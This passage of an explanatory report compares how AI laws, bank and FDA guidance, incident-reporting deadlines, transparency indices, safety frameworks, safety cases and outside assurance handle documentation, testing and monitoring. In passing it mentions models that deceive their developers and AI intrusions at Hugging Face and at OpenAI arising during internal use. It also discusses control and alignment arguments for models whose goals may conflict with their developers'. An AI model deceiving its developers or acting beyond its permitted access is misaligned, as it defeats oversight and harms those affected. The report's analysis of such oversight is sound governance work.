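This exemption gives providers an incentive to leave an old design unchanged or to call a change insignificant. But a provider that relies on it would still need to keep part of the record, a dated list of changes, to show that the design had stayed the same.

The Omnibus also replaced the planned binding template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one. The Commission must publish guidance containing the voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems have to comply. Providers can adapt their plans to their own products, but regulators may find the plans harder to compare. Providers that wait for the guidance will have little time to build a baseline.

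### General-purpose models

Separate duties cover general-purpose models, such as the language model the retailer bought from its supplier. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Developers must document how they trained and tested the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. They must also inform companies that build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limits.

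The retailer can point to that last duty in the Act if the supplier refuses to put such information in the contract. Fine-tuning the model on 200,000 chats is unlikely to make the retailer take on the developer's duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

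The EU AI Act requires developers of ordinary general-purpose models to document their tests, but it doesn't require them to run any particular test or to monitor the model in use. Developers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

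The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. It includes a standard form for documenting a model. Signatories that develop systemic-risk models also commit to sending the authorities a "model report" before release, in which they explain the risks, the evaluations and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They commit to monitoring the model after release and updating the report if new evidence undermines that explanation. For these models, the Code therefore connects documentation, testing and monitoring more closely than the Act does. But signing is voluntary, and a developer can try to show compliance in another way.

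A narrower rule already makes some providers test and monitor. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm William Fry's briefing *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban can cover a general image tool if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people observe or report. To show that its safeguards work, a provider would need pre-release test results and a way to learn of misuse after release, even though its product is not classed as high-risk.

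### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so the main duties on developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.

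Under SB 53, the developer decides which tests to include in its plan and is then held to what it promised, which could encourage it to promise less. Developers must say how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require an independent audit. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a danger that rules tied to a product's release can miss. The intrusion at Hugging Face began during this kind of internal use.

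AB 2013, another California law in force since January 2026, deals only with training data. Developers of generative AI have to publish a summary of the data, including its sources, whether it contains personal information and how the developer cleaned it. The law could apply to the retailer if Californians use its assistant, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes how the system performs.

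AB 2013 would require the retailer to disclose in its summary whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated. The summary would not have to name the model, even though a tester checking for subliminal learning would need that fact most.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

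President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still be useful if companies publish what their auditors find.

### Banks

Banks had detailed guidance on documentation, testing and monitoring long before most AI laws existed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on models used for tasks such as estimating credit losses. SR 11-7 said, "Without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective." It asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what assumptions it relied on and where it might fail.

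US bank regulators replaced their earlier guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says only that adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management", and devotes two sentences to the subject. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the regulators also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

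The new text still links documentation, testing and monitoring. Developers start with a clear statement of purpose, which guides their choice of data and tests. Someone with enough expertise and independence then challenges the model, normally before the bank first uses it. Afterwards, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, and considers adjusting or rebuilding it if it doesn't. Monitoring may also cover the weaknesses that developers identified at the start, much as the retailer's monitors follow its register.

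This detailed guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly evolving. It does cover a conventional model that estimates whether a borrower will repay. A bank that copied the retailer's assistant would have to rely on its general risk management, even though the assistant could pay out money. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so more specific advice may follow.

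For a bank operating in both the United States and the EU, the American guidance on its credit-scoring model is advisory, but the EU will require documentation, testing and monitoring for a similar system from December 2027. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin will supervise such systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

### Medical devices

The FDA's rules for medical devices also apply to devices that use AI, including the documented design checks that the agency introduced in the 1990s. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must submit their documentation and test results to get the agency's permission before selling them. A manufacturer may want to retrain its AI model every few months, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission.

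Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance. It submits a "predetermined change control plan", which has three parts:

- a description of the changes it intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the pass marks and how it will release the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol deals with those risks

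Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and expects hospitals to buy a new kind of scanner. Its plan could allow it to retrain the model on images from that scanner and release the new version without another submission, provided that the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of cases. The plan could not cover adding tumour detection, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

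Such a plan is like the retailer's list of changes that require a new test, except that a regulator has agreed to the list and the pass marks. It covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw and chose to make. If accuracy declines because hospitals have started to treat different patients, the device itself has not changed, so someone has to detect the decline through monitoring.

The duty to monitor is weaker here. Manufacturers must handle complaints, use what they learn to manage risk, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can require further studies of particular devices, but manufacturers have no general duty to measure whether an AI device stays accurate. If the stroke detector began missing 7 percent of strokes instead of 5 percent, each extra miss could look like an ordinary error, and individual hospitals might see too few cases to notice the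 trend.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for high-risk systems. They are easiest to compare with the others side by side.

| Rules | Event | Deadline after the organisation learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
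| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| FDA, medical devices | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | 30 days |
| | Event that needs urgent action to protect public health | 5 working days |

The EU deadlines are upper limits. A provider has to report as soon as it establishes that a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The retailer followed a similar rule when it copied the old help pages before repairing anything.

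Suppose the rail company bought its ranking tool from a supplier, and a recruiter discovers in 2028 that the tool has been marking down women. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. The rail company must immediately tell the supplier, which reports the incident to the authorities. If the supplier can't be reached or doesn't answer within 24 hours, the reporting duty passes to the rail company, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rail company would therefore need enough documentation of its own to describe the system to a regulator.

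All these deadlines start when an organisation learns of an event. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told the Australian agency. But an organisation that monitors less may never learn of an event, so the deadline would never start. A deadline therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor, as in the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

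Reporting duties depend on how a law defines an incident as well as on its deadlines. The Medicare case might not have qualified under SB 53, which mostly concerns death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025 but published a draft almost eight weeks late, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

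### Gaps and enforcement

The table shows what each set of rules requires and where it leaves a layer out.

| Rules | Documentation | Testing | Monitoring | Does one layer feed the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Required | Required | Required | Yes, monitoring data go back into the risk assessment |
| EU, general-purpose models | Required | Only a record of tests | Left out | No |
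| EU, models with systemic risk | Required | Required | Incidents, with wider monitoring under the voluntary Code | Mainly through the Code |
| California, SB 53 | Required | Whatever the developer's plan promises | Mostly incident reports | Partly, through yearly reviews of the plan |
| California, AB 2013 | Training data only | Left out | Left out | No |
| US banking guidance | Advised | Advised | Advised | Yes, but not for generative AI or agents |
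| FDA, medical devices | Required | Required for devices that need approval | Complaints and harm, but no general duty to measure accuracy | Yes, through risk management and change plans |

Monitoring is the layer that lawmakers most often leave out or reduce to incident reports. These reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and considered serious. Fifty unjustified refunds a day would not meet any of the definitions of a reportable incident, nor would a slow decline in accuracy that caused no obvious harm.

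Regulators have had little time to enforce the new AI laws. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Nobody can be fined for breaching the Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems until those requirements apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Germany has chosen its Federal Network Agency as the central authority for enforcing the Act and BaFin as the authority for finance.

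The Omnibus gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office is now also responsible for most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained the underlying model. It can inspect premises, copy records, demand explanations and order a company to retain documents. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that would be about €1.4 million a day. The retailer's assistant runs on another company's model, so national authorities would still supervise it.

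The AI Act allows much larger fines than California's SB 53. For most breaches of the AI Act, a large company can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

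## Checking whether the three layers work

Few of the new AI laws cover an assistant like the retailer's, so a board member, an auditor or a company that wants to buy it will have to check it themselves. Reading every document could take weeks and might show only that they exist. They can check faster by tracing one risk forward to the people who watch for it, and one incident back to the decision that caused it.

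### Following a risk forward

The checker should choose which risk to examine, because a team that chooses its own example will probably offer its best one. For example, a member of the retailer's board might pick the risk of unjustified refunds.

1. She asks for the register entry as it stood on the day of release. It should have a date, a cause (customer ratings as the reward, plus the refund tool) and a severity score with reasons.
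2. She asks which test covers the entry and reads some of the conversations. The test should recreate the cause, so some of the customers should plead, threaten or lie.
3. She compares the date of the pass mark with the date of the result. The pass mark should be older, and someone should be able to explain how it follows from the $550,000 a year that the retailer was willing to lose.
4. She asks staff to set off the monitor. They can use a dummy account to refund an order delivered 45 days ago, then see whether anyone notices and how long it takes.
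5. She phones the owner and asks what they would do if the failure rate doubled. The owner should know the threshold and be able to switch off the refund tool without asking permission.

| Link | Signs that it is broken |
|---|---|
| Register entry | The team wrote it the day after the board asked to see it |
| Test | Every customer in the test is polite |
| Pass mark | It is newer than the result, or nobody can explain the number |
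| Monitor | Nobody notices the dummy refund, or the alarm goes to an unread mailbox |
| Owner | The owner has left the company, has never seen the entry or cannot switch off the tool |

One intact chain could be luck. Suppose a larger company has 40 risks in its register, and eight of them have a broken link. An auditor who follows five risks chosen at random has about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight, and following ten raises that to about 92 percent. Adding the most severe risks to the random sample makes sense, since a broken link matters most there.

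### Following an incident back

The forward check starts from the register, so it can't find a failure that nobody listed, but an incident can reveal one. *Architectural Accountability for AI*, an article by Golovko, an AI architect at Siemens, gives the example of a regulator who reviews a loan decision six months later. The regulator asks why the system declined the applicant at that threshold, when the model's behaviour changed, and who approved the change on what evidence. Golovko argues that if the lender can't answer, its system is well documented but not accountable.

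The board member could ask similar questions about the customer who received the wrong answer about returning a lamp.

The first link is what changed. The investigators traced the wrong answer to a new returns policy and an outdated copy of the help page. The link would have been broken if the assistant's behaviour had changed and nothing on the list could explain it.

She then asks who approved the change. The returns department approved the new policy, but the decision that mattered was the earlier one to refresh the stored copy only once a month. If nobody knows who made that decision, or the record gives a name but no reason, the link is broken. An approval dated after the release is also a bad sign.

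Finally, she checks what the documentation contained before the incident. An entry about the cause may have been missing, or staff may have ignored it. Both problems occurred in the lamp case. The retailer had recorded that one department could edit the help pages without telling the other, but had not set up a working monitor in response. Nobody had recorded the monthly copy. To prevent missing entries, the retailer needs to ask better questions of the people who build its systems. It also needs to give each entry an owner who has to act on it, so that entries aren't ignored.

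Some organisations will reply that they have had no incidents. The board member can use a complaint or a failed test instead. She should also ask how the organisation would know if an incident had occurred, because an assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a day has probably made at least one mistake worth investigating.

### How complete published documentation is

Outsiders usually lack the access these checks require, so a buyer has to start with what a developer has published. Three recent ratings indicate how much that is likely to include.

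*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources with an AI agent and checked what it found. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

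The final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table groups some of the topics by their closest layer.

| Layer | Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | How the company obtained its training data | 31% |
| | Size, content and availability of the data | 15% |
| | Release, including versions and changes | 69% |
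| Testing | Capabilities | 40% |
| | Risks | 32% |
| | Effectiveness and design of safeguards | 37% |
| Monitoring | Post-deployment monitoring | 43% |
| | Usage data | 25% |
| | Who uses the model and in which products | 29% |

The score for post-deployment monitoring is less encouraging than it looks, because a company could get full marks without measuring how often its model makes mistakes after release. The seven indicators cover matters such as rewards for finding flaws, procedures for reporting incidents and ways for users to send feedback.

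The results on testing also show that readers can verify little. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The retailer's testers needed the same information to interpret their score on old customer chats.

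The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and did not assess all the same companies. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so for its newer model.

Information about complete products is even scarcer. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. They searched documents, websites and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each agent, but did not test how the agents behaved. A second person reviewed every entry, and developers had four weeks to correct mistakes.

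Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concerned safety, for a total of 240 across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these, or 56 percent. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card rather than one for the underlying model, although the number is given as two elsewhere in the paper. Platforms that businesses use to build agents had the most gaps, with 66 percent of their safety fields empty. A retailer choosing such a platform would probably have to ask for most of the safety information it needs.

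The third rating covers the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks set out how the companies promise to find and control catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers from SaferAI scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

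Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after deployment, and none scored above 10 percent on having a process for finding unfamiliar risks. The frameworks mostly concern risks that companies have already named, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most would not oblige anyone to look for other dangers in a released model.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard, and other raters might score the same text differently. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues rated.

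### Unpublished or nonexistent

The index doesn't show whether the developers of those 25 agents ran safety tests. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they have confirmed that something does not exist. Some of the developers may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, and others may not have tested at all.

A buyer can often find out by asking. The retailer could send each supplier a short list of questions and accept any of three answers: the document, a signed statement that the supplier has it but will not share it, or a signed statement that it does not exist. The last answer may be more useful than silence, because the retailer then knows which tests it has to run itself. If a supplier says its results are confidential, the retailer could ask to read them under a confidentiality agreement.

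Researchers have less bargaining power than customers. Staufer and colleagues received a response from 23 percent of the companies they contacted, and substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached did not take part and were not scored, including one that said its team was too busy.

Conversely, companies sometimes publish commitments and then do not keep them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They rated the frameworks at face value, so a company with careful habits and a vague policy could score lower than one that wrote a detailed policy and ignored it.

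The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Meta scored 21 percent in this rating and Google DeepMind 20 percent. In another assessment, AI Lab Watch, which also covers evidence beyond the frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. A buyer should therefore find out what a rating measures before using it to choose a supplier.

### Box-ticking and publicity

Some critics doubt that more documentation would help. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the scholar Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Verma and colleagues mean this largely as praise, since an audit can push an organisation to keep better records. But an organisation may also learn to produce whatever is easy to audit, such as a completed form, and neglect what is harder to check. Verma and colleagues add that many AI developers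 regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, which makes this more likely.

One way documents can mislead is by going out of date. Golovko notes that a description of the training data often starts to fall behind after the first retraining. It can still look complete while describing a version of the system that is no longer in use.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of nine agents reported scores on capability benchmarks but often said little about the agents' safety. They call this a weak form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes general principles and withholds most of the evidence needed to judge the risk. Wan and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to do this, because a good capability score attracts customers, while a published risk could help someone sue.

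Vague limits are the main problem in the safety frameworks. Many set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without explaining how much help is meaningful, or say the company "may consider" a pause. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. A company can't be shown to have broken a limit it never defined, though some vagueness is reasonable when nobody knows how to measure a risk well. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them.

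A model card published after release can't help the first customers decide whether to use the model. It also can't have influenced the decision to release it, unless the company already had an internal version.

### Whether the remedies work

Golovko proposes having the system write its own records so that they don't become outdated. Software can log where data came from as they enter training, and which version of a model is running. When the system makes a decision that affects someone, it can record the version, the inputs and the threshold that applied. People would still have to explain why they made a change, because a log can only show that they made it. Thresholds belong in a file that keeps every earlier version, so that nobody can loosen one without leaving a trace.

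Golovko proposes that the software that releases a new model should not run without a named person's signed approval. A company could require a model card in the same way. This would stop a team from forgetting a step under pressure, but the software can only check that a file exists, so someone could still sign a card without reading it. Golovko also insists that the named person have real power to stop a release, since otherwise the signature is a formality.

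These designs are sensible, and the retailer could adopt most of them cheaply. But Golovko offers no data on whether companies that use them have fewer failures or can explain failures faster. Faster explanations are easier to believe, given how much the retailer's investigators relied on their list of changes.

One remedy for selective results is to tie each claim to evidence that others can examine. Wan and colleagues now count an evaluation as reproducible only if the company releases its code and prompts. By that standard, only IBM, of the 13 companies, had a reproducible evaluation of risks, and none had one for its safeguards, so there are too few examples to judge whether the remedy works.

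There is slightly better evidence that outside pressure makes companies disclose more. During the scoring of the transparency index, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they met a commitment to protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues found such information for eight of 13 companies, and attribute the improvement partly to disclosures companies made for the index.

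This effect may not last. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, partly because it put more effort into its answers. Outsiders learned more about the company, but the index can't show whether its model testing improved.

### Safety cases

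Even accurate documents leave the reader to work out whether the system is safe enough. A safety case is an explicit, structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. The writer divides this overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

The retailer could write one for refunds. The overall claim is that the assistant will lose no more than $550,000 a year through unjustified refunds. This depends on several others:

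- **The failure rate was at most 0.1 percent at release.** The evidence is the test of 3,000 conversations without a failure.
- **The test resembled real use.** The documentation shows that the team drew its situations at random from past chats that it had kept out of training.
- **Staff would notice if the rate rose.** The monitoring plan gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate within about five days.
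- **An average unjustified refund costs $30.** The evidence is the payment record.

Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion now has to say which claim is wrong. Readers can also see more easily what a change would affect. If the retailer began selling furniture and the average unjustified refund rose to $60, the test result could still be correct, but the possible loss would be about $1.1 million a year. The safety case would then fail because of the average refund, which has nothing to do with the model.

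The argument depends on all four claims, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81 percent. Finding the weakest claim is therefore more useful than counting the pieces of evidence. The weakest is probably the claim that the test resembles real use, because the past chats were with human employees.

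Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument in safety cases for advanced AI. An inability argument is that the system can't do the harmful thing. If the retailer removed the refund tool, for example, the assistant could not pay anyone. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the system tried to cause it, as when the payment software rejects any order that is too old. An alignment argument is that the system is unlikely to try to cause harm. The retailer would find this argument the hardest to support, since it trained the assistant on customers' ratings.

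When Stelling and colleagues rated developers' frameworks, few developers had made such arguments in detail, and none had fully explained why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a level it had defined as acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, with 50 percent, partly because it linked its security levels to specific threats. OpenAI scored 25 percent. It listed five things that should be true of a model whose goals might conflict with its developer's, such as that the model can't carry out tasks on its own, but it gave no measure an outsider could use to check whether it had achieved these aims.

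The person who writes a safety case usually works for the organisation that wants to release the system. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. The retailer could ask a second person to write the best case against release and give both cases to whoever makes the decision.

### Assurance by outsiders

Outsiders often distrust internal audits for the same reason, and Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results. Some laws require an independent assessment, but most organisations that want one have to arrange it themselves, and there is no standard method.

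Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose one. They distinguish assurance from an audit, which in their usage examines a system's results, usually after release. Assurance also covers the process that produced those results, takes place throughout development and aims to improve the system as well as to judge it. Their prototype has four parts:

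- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for everyone involved, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects
- a scoring guide that compares the organisation's work with good practice at each stage
- a template for the final report, with recommendations

An assessor filling in the table for the retailer before launch would have noticed that nobody was responsible for the combination of the ratings and the refund tool. Interviews with customers might also reveal problems that aren't in any of the documents.

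Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems, one that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. But the researchers carried out both trials themselves, so it is unclear how well other assessors would do. They acknowledge that a one-off audit might find similar problems, but argue that a standard method makes results comparable and lets organisations know what to expect. They call for larger and longer studies.

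A buyer should check how independent an assessor is. Kim and colleagues define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition alone, an employee from another department of the same company would qualify.

The largest developers have begun to promise more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could trace a risk forward through the three layers or an incident back through them, which readers of a system card can't do. They might also see models used only inside the company, like those behind OpenAI's 2026 intrusions.

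The value of these pledges will depend on their terms, including how much the evaluators may examine and what happens if they disagree with the company. OpenAI, for example, asked METR and Redwood Research to study only one week of the Hugging Face case. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. It would also be sensible to replace embedded evaluators regularly so that they stay independent of the developers.

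When a company has embedded evaluators, a board member or buyer can ask who pays the evaluators, which records they can't see, and whether they can publish a bad result without the company's permission. If they need permission, the absence of published bad results is weak evidence that the system is safe.
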